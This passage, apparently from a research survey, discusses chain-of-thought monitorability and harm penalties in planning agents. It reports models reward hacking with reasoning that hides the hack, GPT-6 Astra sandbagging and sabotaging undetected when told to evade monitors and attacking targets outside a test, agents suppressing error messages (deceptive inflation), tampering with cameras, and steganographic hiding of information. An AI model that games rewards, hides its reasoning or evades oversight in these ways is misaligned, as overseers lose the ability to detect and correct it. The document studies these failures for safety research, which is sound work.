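In the length task, some answers were three times as long as the limit, even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code", so the monitor had nothing to assess. When the reasoning contained a draft of the program, the monitor could often find the bug. Replacing a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the two scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, and none of that gain came from the judging task.

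Yan and Hewitt explain the result without assuming that the model has a motive to conceal anything. The model reasons mostly about what the prompt tells it, while training shifts its answers towards whatever earns reward, and nothing in this process requires the reasoning and the answers to agree.

Yan and Hewitt also gave chains of thought from the hacking models to the original base models, which had never trained on the faulty reward, and had them write the answers. In the length task, about 90% of these answers exceeded the limit. This suggests that the reasoning could still steer a model towards the rewarded behaviour, for instance by listing many topics to cover, even though the monitor usually did not flag it.

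The monitor did not see the answers, so the 18% is not the detection rate of a complete safety system. In the length task, a word count would have exposed every hack. The judging task is also hard for any monitor, because a strong preference for one response looks suspicious only to someone who knows that people rated the two equally. The experiment measures how much the reasoning helps a monitor when the answer is unavailable or inconclusive, and in these tasks it helped little.

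To test whether the contradiction between prompt and reward caused the problem, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt in the length task. Average monitorability stayed low, at 0.19 without the limit and 0.21 with it, but the models differed. Monitorability fell for two of them and rose from 0.23 to 0.37 for gpt-oss-120b, which tended to list the topics it would cover. However, a long answer breaks no instruction when the prompt states no limit, so it is hard to call it a hack.

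A smaller observation by Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests another influence. They told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. In one run, training included a KL penalty, a common addition that penalizes a model for moving far from its original output probabilities. When that model hacked, its reasoning did not match its output. In a run without the penalty, the reasoning matched. Perhaps the penalty kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, which would have contained no plan to cheat. Two runs are too few to confirm this explanation, but they suggest that a term in the reward can affect a model's reasoning even if nobody added it to make the reasoning look better.

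### Describing the reward to the model

Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy based on their finding that models talk about what is in the prompt. If the prompt described what the reward really favours, the model might talk about that too. But developers usually don't know how their reward is faulty.

The method therefore begins with an ordinary training run. Every ten steps, the developer saves the model's answers to 50 set questions, along with their rewards. After the run, another language model reads the answers to the five questions on which rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what earns a high reward. The developer tries each description in the prompt of the untrained base model and keeps the one that raises its reward the most. In the judging task, one description was that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality".

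Training then restarts from the base model. Half of the attempts at each question include the description in the prompt, but the update teaches the model to produce the successful attempts from the ordinary prompt alone. Because attempts that mention the real objective tend to earn more reward, the model learns to mention it unprompted.

After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacking answers instead of 18%. The main monitorability score rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the score for recognising the reward rose from 0.17 to 0.59. In the coding task, the reasoning now contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

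The models still hacked 79% of the time, compared with 87% before. Most of that decrease came from gpt-oss-120b on the length task, where the hack rate fell from 100% to 45% and monitorability did not improve. False alarms also became more common. Some result from the labelling, since a program that fails every test does not count as a hack even if the model said in its reasoning that it would try to write a faulty one. Others are real mistakes by the monitor. In the judging task, the control model was told in the description of the correct reward to aim for a tie "regardless of response quality", and the monitor flagged reasoning that followed this advice.

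The remedy gives the model a description of the objective that a second model has inferred from the rewards, so it can't be expected to reveal an aim that the description misses. If the description is accurate, a developer could use it to repair the reward instead, which would be better where feasible. The method is most useful for rewards that are known to be faulty and hard to fix.

### Reasoning graded by accident

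Even a developer that wants to keep the chain of thought out of the reward may fail. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders, the language models that score transcripts during reinforcement learning, had seen the reasoning of the models they were grading. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to scan its training runs for such errors. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, saw an early draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

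For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the monitorability score, which comes from the same research that Yan and Hewitt draw on, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. In further experiments, it graded reasoning on purpose, and all but one of these experiments exposed more samples to grading than the training of any released model had. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI tracked did not change substantially.

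Redwood Research mostly agrees with this conclusion. According to the review, the evidence removes about 80% of the additional concern about deploying these models that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about changes too rare for such measurements to detect. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down only those. That would be 15 trajectories in a million. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, apparently a multiplication error.) Training could remove these mentions and leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, so the average monitorability score would not move.

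Whether so little pressure could have such an effect depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood thinks even a tiny fraction of that run could plausibly exceed the training used in almost all research on how quickly monitorability degrades. It estimates a perhaps 3% chance that the exposure suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the reasoning would still usually reveal a harmful action when the model attempted one, but the developer would have lost an early sign that something was wrong with the model's goals.

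The review also shows that much of this rests on trust in OpenAI. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood thought the published material would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable evidence.

Anthropic had already disclosed a larger exposure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports, citing Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, that a technical error gave the reward function access to about 8% of the chains of thought during that model's training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4 had also been open to grading, apparently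 because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

Neither percentage measures how strongly training pushed on the reasoning. A grader that ignores the chain of thought exerts no pressure even if it sees all of it, while one that reacts strongly to a few phrases may exert pressure even if it sees the reasoning much less often. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models express less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of training. It suspects that the main cause is indirect pressure from training the output, rather than the accidents, since the models do not clearly separate their output from their reasoning.

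The same post praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning free of such optimisation. OpenAI made its own disclosure later. If specialists who follow these companies closely could not tell whether a model's reasoning had been optimised in this way, it is hard to interpret a monitor finding no problems in a commercial model without knowing how the model was trained.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

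OpenAI now tests monitorability with several kinds of monitor. One reads the task and the chain of thought, another reads the task and the model's actions, and a full-context monitor reads all three. For each monitor, OpenAI measures recall, the share of misbehaviour it catches, under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which OpenAI gives the model a reason to avoid detection.

It also measures controllability, a model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. A model that lacks this ability will have difficulty keeping incriminating statements out of its reasoning, even if it has a reason to. In a post, OpenAI called this limitation of frontier models "reassuring for AI safety".

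That reassurance has weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that controllability rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding that monitorability is "significantly lower" at most output lengths even when the monitor sees the full context.

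When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the internal monitors missed. In one evaluation, Astra occasionally evaded a monitor that saw only its reasoning after simply being told that the monitor would read it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

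OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The cause is unknown. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place, so a penalty on the reasoning probably doesn't explain the rise. The rise correlates with a large increase in what Astra can do without writing any reasoning. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have increased about tenfold. A model that needs written reasoning less has more freedom in what it writes, which would fit the correlation, but OpenAI has not shown that one change causes the other.

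Several commentators point instead to Astra's architecture. Astra is a looped transformer, so it can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next token. This lets it do longer calculations that never appear in the text. Forkast attributes the less legible reasoning to this design. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the increase in controllability, but that statement does not cover every aspect of monitorability, and outsiders cannot test it. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They expect other companies to adopt and extend the technique until models reason in steps that people cannot read at all.

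OpenAI released Astra despite these findings because its evaluations show that the model behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if Astra is harder to monitor, it will also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour, and the simulation does not separate this effect from a real improvement. OpenAI argues that many highly destructive behaviours would be visible from the model's actions alone. It concedes that this does not help with subtler cases such as deliberate underperformance, which looks like an honest mistake.

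Astra's reasoning is still of some use to inspectors. The AI Security Institute placed the model in simulated cybersecurity tests with apparent internet access. When the instructions did not specify whether internet use was allowed, it attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs. In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely, Astra's chain of thought always considered what the task permitted, so a monitor would have had relevant text to read, though the model still often went beyond what was permitted. But OpenAI warns that if future models decline in the same way, it will probably soon have much less confidence that its present monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

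## How a penalty on predicted harm could produce plans that only look harmless

In a reasoning model, the same weights produce the reasoning trace and choose the action, so training that penalises one can change both. A planning agent can keep forecasting separate from choosing, so a penalty on predicted harm may change only which plan the planner picks and leave the world model's forecasts exactly as they were. The planner can still end up picking plans that only look harmless.

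As before, the planner picks the plan a with the highest R̂(a) − λĤ(a), the predicted reward minus λ times the predicted harm. The harm term can come from a cost function that designers apply to the predicted states, as in LeCun's guardrails, or from the world model itself. In the definition Wang and colleagues use, the model predicts both a reward and a safety cost at each step, and Ĥ(a) is then the sum of those costs over the rollout.

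A harmful plan can have a low Ĥ(a) because the model makes a chance error about that plan, because training under the penalty has lowered the model's harm forecasts, or because the harm happens somewhere the forecast does not cover. A more accurate world model would help with chance errors, but not with harm that the forecast misses because the plan itself has turned a camera to the wall.

### One error among many candidates

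Suppose that every harmful plan earns more reward than every safe one, and that the world model has a 2% chance of missing the harm in each harmful plan, independently of the other plans and of the plan's reward. Suppose also that the penalty is large enough to rank any plan with predicted harm below the safe ones. The planner then picks a harmful plan whenever the world model misses the harm in at least one of them. With N harmful candidates, the chance of that is 1 − 0.98ᴺ.

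| Harmful candidates | Chance of unseen harm with the penalty | Chance of unseen harm with no penalty and an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

In the last column, the planner ignores harm and picks the plan with the highest reward. An inspector then reads the plan's rollout and stops the robot if the rollout shows harm. The chosen plan is always harmful, but its rollout shows the harm 98% of the time.

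The inspector's method leaves the robot idle whenever the inspector stops it. With one harmful candidate, the penalty is the better choice, because the risk is 2% either way and the robot delivers its crate safely the rest of the time. With 100 harmful candidates, the penalized planner picks a harmful plan in 87% of cases. That is still better than the same planner with neither a penalty nor an inspector, which would pick a harmful plan every time. But readers can no longer use the rollouts to tell whether a plan is harmful, because every plan the penalized planner picks has a clean rollout.

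A heavier penalty does not help. In the warehouse example, the robot takes the short route, with its visible collision, when λ is below 1, and goes behind the shelving when λ is above 1. No value of λ makes it take the safe route, because the penalty on a harm the model does not predict is λ times zero.

A more accurate model helps, but the miss rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01% to keep the risk at 1% with 100 harmful candidates. There could also be many more than 100. The planner that Jia and colleagues studied scores 9,000 action sequences per decision. If 900 of those were harmful and the errors were independent, a model with a 2% miss rate would predict no harm for about 18 of them.

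The errors would not be independent, however. Hundreds of those sequences would move the robot along nearly the same path, and a model that loses track of a worker on one of them will usually do so on the others. The risk therefore depends on how many separate ways the model can miss a harm. In the extreme case, a single cause makes the model miss the harm in all the candidates or in none, and the risk stays at 2% however many candidates there are. If 100 harmful plans fall into ten groups and the plans in each group share their errors, the risk is 18%, the same as for ten independent plans.

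Shared errors also tend to persist. If the model leaves anyone standing behind a certain shelf out of its predictions today, it will probably do so tomorrow. The 2% may then be the share of warehouses in which the robot fails repeatedly, with no failures in the others. Selection also favours plans from unfamiliar regions, where the model's errors are largest, so the top-ranked plans may have a higher miss rate than the average for harmful plans.

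All of this depends on the harmful plan having a higher predicted reward than the safe one. If the route behind the shelving had a predicted reward of 6 instead of 9, the planner would take the long route for 7, and the model's error would not matter. The penalty also works as intended in a middle case, where 100 safe and 100 harmful plans draw their rewards from the same distribution. It reduces the chance that the planner picks a harmful plan from 50% to about 2%, because only about two harmful plans remain alongside the 100 safe ones.

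The penalty affects the planner's choice only if, without it, some harmful plan would score higher than the best safe plan. Such plans don't have to be common. The N in the formula counts only these plans. A wider search can raise N by finding more of them, but it can also lower N by finding a better safe plan. The net effect depends on the task.

Theory adds little here. If harm depends only on states and actions, the penalty is one more term in the reward, so the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies unchanged to the penalised score. The paper also proves a version for policies that can change between time steps, which include the fixed action sequences a planner searches through. Neither result is specific to harms the model misses.

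### What it would take for the model to learn to understate harm

A planner with a fixed world model does not learn, so its risk of choosing a plan that only looks harmless is the same on its thousandth decision as on its first. The model will predict less harm for the same plans only if training changes its weights in a way that lowers the penalty.

A small calculation shows what would happen then. Suppose that a plan leads to a collision 30% of the time and that the model predicts a collision with probability p̂. The usual training loss for such a prediction, the cross-entropy, is on average smallest when p̂ is 0.3. Now add a penalty μp̂ to the same loss. The minimum moves to the value of p̂ that satisfies

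0.3 − p̂ = μp̂(1 − p̂).

The model learns to predict a 16% chance of collision with μ at 1, and a 5% chance with μ at 5. The plan has not changed, and people still get hit 30% of the time. In this simple case, someone who knew μ could calculate the 30% from the 5%, but a large network would not distort its forecasts so neatly.

Whether real agents contain anything like the μp̂ term depends on which losses train which weights. The answer differs among three well-documented designs: DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*), MuZero (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*), and TD-MPC2, a planner for robot-like control tasks (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023, *TD-MPC2*).

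| System | What trains the world model | What trains the policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Reproducing the sensor input; predicting the next internal state, the reward and whether the episode continues | High returns in imagined rollouts |
| MuZero | Matching the observed rewards, the later returns and the moves that the search preferred | The same loss, through the moves that the search preferred |
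| TD-MPC2 | Matching the encoding of the next observation, the observed reward and an estimate of later rewards | High estimated value |

In DreamerV3, the world model learns from replayed experience, while the policy learns from rollouts that the world model generates. If designers subtract a harm penalty from the returns in these rollouts, the policy's loss treats each return as a fixed number and adjusts only the probabilities of the actions, so it does not push the forecasts towards optimism. But if the world model repeatedly fails to predict the harm an action would cause, that action scores well across many rollouts, and training makes the policy more likely to choose it.

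Designers could also add a harm predictor and train it on recorded accidents, just as DreamerV3's reward predictor trains on recorded rewards. This would make the forecasts more informative, because training would encourage the internal state to keep information that helps predict accidents. The strength of this effect is uncertain. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the internal state, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. A worker who fills 1% of the image accounts for only about 1% of the pixels that the model has to reconstruct.

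Another of DreamerV3's losses makes the internal states easier to predict, which favours leaving out erratic details such as people's behaviour. DreamerV3 gives this loss a weight of only 0.1 and switches it off below a threshold, to keep the states from losing too much information.

MuZero trains all its weights together with one loss, so the penalty necessarily affects the predictor too. If designers subtract 5 points from the observed reward whenever the robot hits someone, the model learns to predict the lower reward, and its loss is still smallest when the prediction is right. So training does not push MuZero to underestimate harms that show up in the reward.

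If a collision carries a 5-point penalty, a 10-point delivery with a collision and a 5-point delivery without one both score 5, and MuZero's hidden state need not distinguish them. The penalty may well make the robot more careful, but an inspector who opens the rollout will still find only a 5, with no sign of whether anyone gets hurt. A separate output for harm would solve this.

MuZero's value predictions are also less tied to observation than its reward predictions. In Atari games, the training target for the value is the sum of several observed rewards and the search's own estimate of all later rewards. If this estimate leaves out a later collision, so does the target. In board games the target is the final result, so this problem does not arise. TD-MPC2 relies on its own estimates even more, since its target contains only one observed reward. To counter overestimates, it trains five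 value networks and uses the lower of two estimates picked at random.

In TD-MPC2, the policy learns to maximise the estimated value of its actions, and the paper specifies that the gradients of this objective reach only the policy. This restriction keeps the μp̂ term out. Without it, training could raise the objective by altering the dynamics model so that every action seemed to lead to a good outcome. The accuracy losses would limit this change, as the cross-entropy did in the calculation, but the forecasts would still shift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, so the safeguard is part of a leading design. A team that fine-tuned the whole agent end to end on a single score would remove it, perhaps without thinking of this as a safety decision.

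Even where no gradient from the penalty reaches the world model, the penalty affects the data. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 both train on experience that the agent collects as it goes. An agent that steers clear of predicted collisions collects few records of collisions, which leaves the model with less to learn from about the very events that the penalty is for. (If the robot does hit someone and its sensors record it, the next round of training works against the error.)

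### When one network forecasts, acts and judges

Wang and colleagues describe a newer family of systems in which a single model predicts both the future and the action, or both the future and a score for it. They worry that shared representations and data lead to common-mode failure, in which several parts fail together for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster and a separate safety judge each miss 2% of harms. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.04% of harms. If both use the same internal state, and that state no longer represents the worker, the judge misses the same harms as the forecaster and the figure stays at 2%.

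In joint systems, the penalty can also change the forecasts. Suppose a network outputs an action together with a short video of what will follow. For the same turn into an aisle, the video sometimes shows a worker in the way and sometimes a clear floor. If training favours outputs whose video a judge rates as safe, the clear-floor video becomes more likely for that turn, but the robot turns into the aisle as often as before. If the judge instead rated only real footage recorded after the turn, training would not favour either video.

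The extreme case is a language model that writes its own forecast. Suppose an AI assistant has to free up space on a server and must first write down what its command will do. An honest forecast would say that the command deletes the customers' backups, and a monitor penalises that forecast. Training then favours attempts in which the assistant chooses a different command, but also attempts in which it runs the same command and writes only that this will free 200 gigabytes. Which becomes more common depends on how often the model produces each to begin with and how much reward the deletion earns.

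Penalising a model for the harm it predicts is a form of chain-of-thought training, because the forecast is text that the model writes before it acts, and the penalty changes the weights that produce that text. The experiments on reasoning models therefore apply almost directly, including the one by Skaf and colleagues in which a model stopped using the penalised notation but kept using the same method.

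Forecasts have an advantage over other reasoning because someone can compare them with what happens. A developer could reward forecasts that come true, which would bring back the accuracy term from the calculation. As the 16% and 5% figures show, this reward would not fully cancel the penalty. It also would not discourage the assistant's second forecast, because the command does free 200 gigabytes.

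### Details that the picture does not show

Someone inspecting DreamerV3's forecasts sees pictures that a decoder produces from the model's internal states. The policy never uses those pictures. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), it learns from trajectories of internal states, and the decoder reconstructs observations. The agent can therefore respond to information that the pictures don't show.

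An early and much-cited example of an image carrying hidden information comes from *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017). Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN, an image-translation system, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and another turned the map back into a photograph. They were trained to produce maps that a separate network would judge to be real, and reconstructed photographs that matched the originals.

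The reconstructed photographs contained details that seemed to be missing from the maps. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed plain grey there. Amplifying the map's contrast revealed a faint, fine-grained signal in areas that looked empty. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed it. Smoother disturbances had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine grain and not in the visible map.

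Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a plain map cannot hold enough information to restore the original. By hiding the details in the map, the system could make it look plain and still restore the photograph, though nobody had trained it to conceal anything. The second network also adapted during training, so that smaller and smaller changes to the map could control its output.

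The requirement that the maps look like maps penalised them for their appearance, while the other aim made the unwanted detail useful. A world model would face the same pressures if training penalised decoded pictures that show harm, the penalty affected the weights that produce those pictures, and the model still needed the information about harm to predict its reward. DreamerV3 does not meet these conditions. Its training does not penalise pictures for showing harm, and its policy reads the internal state directly, so information does not have to pass through the picture. It is more likely that the worker would be missing from the picture simply because the decoder draws small objects badly. A harm predictor that reads the internal state might still catch the danger, but a person could not easily check it.

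Chu and colleagues also warn against training objectives that feed the output of one network into another, because one network may exploit the other's weak points. Using gradient descent, they could find a barely visible change to almost any map that made the second network produce a photograph of their choice. A planner does something similar when it follows the gradient of a learned harm score back through the world model. It may arrive at actions whose predicted pictures contain whatever faint pattern the scoring network associates with safety. The planner has much less freedom than Chu and colleagues had, since it can change the pictures only by changing the actions, but it is unclear how much protection this gives.

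### A correct forecast of a misleading picture

The warehouse robot could also take a fourth route, on which it brushes against the pole holding the walkway camera, turns the camera to the wall, and then hits the worker. The world model correctly predicts that the camera will show a wall. If the harm score depends on the predicted footage, this plan gets no penalty. Training on more data would not change the score, because the records from this camera would confirm the prediction.

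*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about this problem. It describes an agent that predicts what its cameras will show and plans its actions so that the predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, so the footage would look good whatever was really happening. In the report's main example, restated in the forum post *Core assumptions of ELK*, the agent runs a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. A plan that loses the diamond but leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera would look perfect.

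To predict such footage correctly, the model must account for the photograph. Christiano and colleagues say the model "knows" (their quotation marks) that someone has tampered with the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the model to report such facts. According to ARC, the core difficulty is learning how to translate between the AI's model of the world and a human's. The AI's internal states are not labeled "diamond" or "photograph of a diamond", and people can label training examples only in cases they can judge.

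Unlike a planner that exploits its model's errors, a planner that tampers with the camera gets just the footage it predicted.

### What the evaluator makes of a missing error message

*Eliciting latent knowledge* relies on thought experiments. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a related problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two attempts at a task and training makes the preferred kind of behaviour more likely. The agent can observe everything that happens, but the evaluator sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest and uses that belief to judge which attempt is better. Training therefore favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator.

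In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator reads a log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, install CUDA in the normal way, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. The agent gets 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 if it installs CUDA successfully. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, and a further r points if it hides the failure, because people dislike not being told.

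Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and r is 1. A successful attempt is worth 11 points in total and appears in the log whichever command the agent uses. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5, or −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the log then shows only that the driver is in place, as it would if the agent had stopped there. If an evaluator who sees such a log thinks a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely, the evaluator will value the attempt at the average of −5 and 1, which is −2.

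| After installing the driver, the agent | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The normal installation is the best choice, but training on this evaluator's feedback selects the one that suppresses errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent scores better by making the evaluator overestimate its performance.

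More suspicion would solve the problem here, because the agent hides errors only while the evaluator's probability that a log without a CUDA message conceals a failure is below 5/(5 + r). This threshold is 83% when r is 1 and 50% when r is 5. A stronger dislike of concealment therefore helps, since the evaluator allows for harms that the log does not show. Raising λ in the warehouse does not have this effect, because a planner that treats a clean rollout as proof of safety does not allow for harms missing from the rollout.

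Suspicion has its own price. Suppose that the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% suspicious. Stopping after the driver is now the best choice and is worth 1 point, but to the evaluator it seems worth −4.4. A normal installation is worth −2.5 on average and looks it. So the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt leaves a clear record. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that, when what the evaluator sees follows deterministically from what happens, feedback that selects a policy which isn't truly the best must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. (The comparison is with a truly best policy that the feedback would not have selected.)

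Lang and colleagues tested whether training could correct for the evaluator's limited view, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of four cases. It failed in the case from the table, where the agent kept suppressing errors. A successful installation produces the same log with either command, so the evaluator's comparisons cannot show how much people value one command over the other.

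These are tiny tasks, and the mathematics assumes unlimited feedback from an evaluator who is consistent but doesn't know the agent's policy. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy would not be fooled, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic. The agent in the example also has no world model, and its evaluator reads a record of the past. But a person who judges a decoded rollout is in much the same position, because the rollout leaves out some of what would happen. The penalty then depends on what the person assumes about the missing part.

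### Asking the model instead of watching it

The evaluator could ask the world model instead of guessing. Designers could give the model an output that answers questions such as "Will anyone get hurt?" and train it on cases where they know the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what such training can achieve.

Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about those three measurements. They cannot check its answers about sunshine, which the reports don't record but the system may be able to infer. The developers want the system to be honest, meaning that it reports its best estimate whether or not they can check it.

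A system that reports what it believes would score perfectly in such training, but so would one that predicts which answer the developers would rate as true and gives that answer. As long as the developers' ratings are correct, the two systems give identical answers, so no amount of feedback can distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the developers would be mistaken. Asked about the vault with the photograph in front of the camera, the honest system answers that the diamond is gone, while the other answers that it is there, because a person watching the footage would conclude that.

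Friedl and colleagues derive their impossibility theorem from this. A training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour cannot be certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem also covers systems that only answer questions, so it would apply to a question-answering output on a world model.

The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't estimate how often training would produce the second kind of system. Predicting what an evaluator would believe might be harder to learn than reporting the facts, in which case honest systems could be common. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internal workings as well as its answers.

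## What happens in systems that act on predicted harm

Proofs and thought experiments can't show how often a real agent would end up with plans that only look harmless. Measuring that would require an experiment that varies the penalty and compares the harm predicted for the chosen plans with the harm those plans cause. No such experiment seems to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from safe reinforcement learning, where agents plan or train on costs that a world model predicts, and from language-model agents that may act only if a forecast of the consequences looks acceptable.

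### Plans that meet the limit in the model

Safe RL usually limits the total harm an agent is expected to cause, such as collisions, instead of applying a fixed penalty. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while staying below that limit. An agent that plans with a learned model can only check the harm the model predicts. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this check fails and proposed a correction.

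The simplest test used an 8 × 8 grid with random rewards and costs, where one move in five could slip in a random direction. In each of 30 rounds, the agent collected 500 moves of experience, updated its model and computed the best policy with a predicted cost of at most 0.1. Every policy therefore met the limit in the model, but about 10 of the 30 exceeded it in reality, on average over 100 different grids.

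Most of these violations were probably small, since the average real cost at the end of training was 0.097, with a standard deviation of 0.008 between grids. A policy that maximises reward tends to use its whole cost allowance, so even a slight underestimate of the cost can push the real cost over the limit, without the agent finding a model error as strange as a ball passing through a cup.

The correction adds a charge κu to the predicted cost of each step, where u measures how uncertain the model is about that state and action, and κ sets the weight of the charge. If the charge covers the effect of the model's error everywhere, any policy that meets the limit with the charge included also meets it in reality. For a small finite world, Ma and colleagues derive

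u = √[ (|S| / 8n) · ln(4|S||A| / δ) ],

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, n the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. With 64 states, 4 actions and δ at 5%, u is about √(79/n). The error that u is meant to bound cannot exceed 1, so the formula tells the agent nothing until it has tried an action about 80 times in the same state. The whole experiment supplied 15,000 moves, or 59 per state and action on average.

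Ma and colleagues therefore use κ/√n in practice and adjust κ after each round, raising it when the actual harm exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. With this adjustment, no policy exceeded the limit in any of the 100 grids, and the agent earned almost as much reward as it did without the penalty.

They also tested a search-based planner on a simulated running robot, whose cost was its speed.

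| Weight κ | Reward | Real cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Adjusted using the real cost | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

With κ at 0, the planner preferred plans whose predicted cost was within the limit, but the real cost was 30% above the limit. Acting on the forecasts still reduced the cost, which reached 344 with a planner that ignored it.

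The table lists only real costs, so the overrun is an indirect sign of the gap between prediction and reality. The table also can't show whether a heavier penalty on harm widens that gap, because κ, unlike λ in the earlier formula, makes the planner avoid plans that the model is unsure about, whether or not they look harmful.

Even for κ, a higher value was not always safer. In a racing game where the planner saw only images, the car was supposed never to skid. It skidded in about 30 of 200 episodes with κ at 1 and in 52 with κ at 10, and it also earned less reward at 10. Ma and colleagues warn that too large a weight discourages exploration and makes training unstable.

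### Making harm count for more

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, varied a penalty on harm itself. In their method, an engineer defines which states are unsafe, such as those where a robot has fallen over. A rollout that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives a reward of −C at every later step.

They work out how large C has to be. Suppose rewards per step lie between r_min and r_max, the discount factor is γ, and a fall comes at most H steps after it has become unavoidable. If the agent predicts perfectly, safe actions always score higher than unsafe ones when

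C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and H at 10, the penalty C has to exceed about 0.106. The agent receives this penalty at every step after a fall, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 points at the moment of the fall. An agent heading for a fall can collect at most 9.6 points first, and the single penalty, discounted over ten steps, just cancels them.

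When the model is imperfect, the proof holds only if the model outputs a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent assumes the worst of them. If the set leaves out the fall, no value of C protects the agent. The guarantee doesn't cover the agent in the experiments, which averaged over an ensemble of models because assuming the worst made it too cautious to explore.

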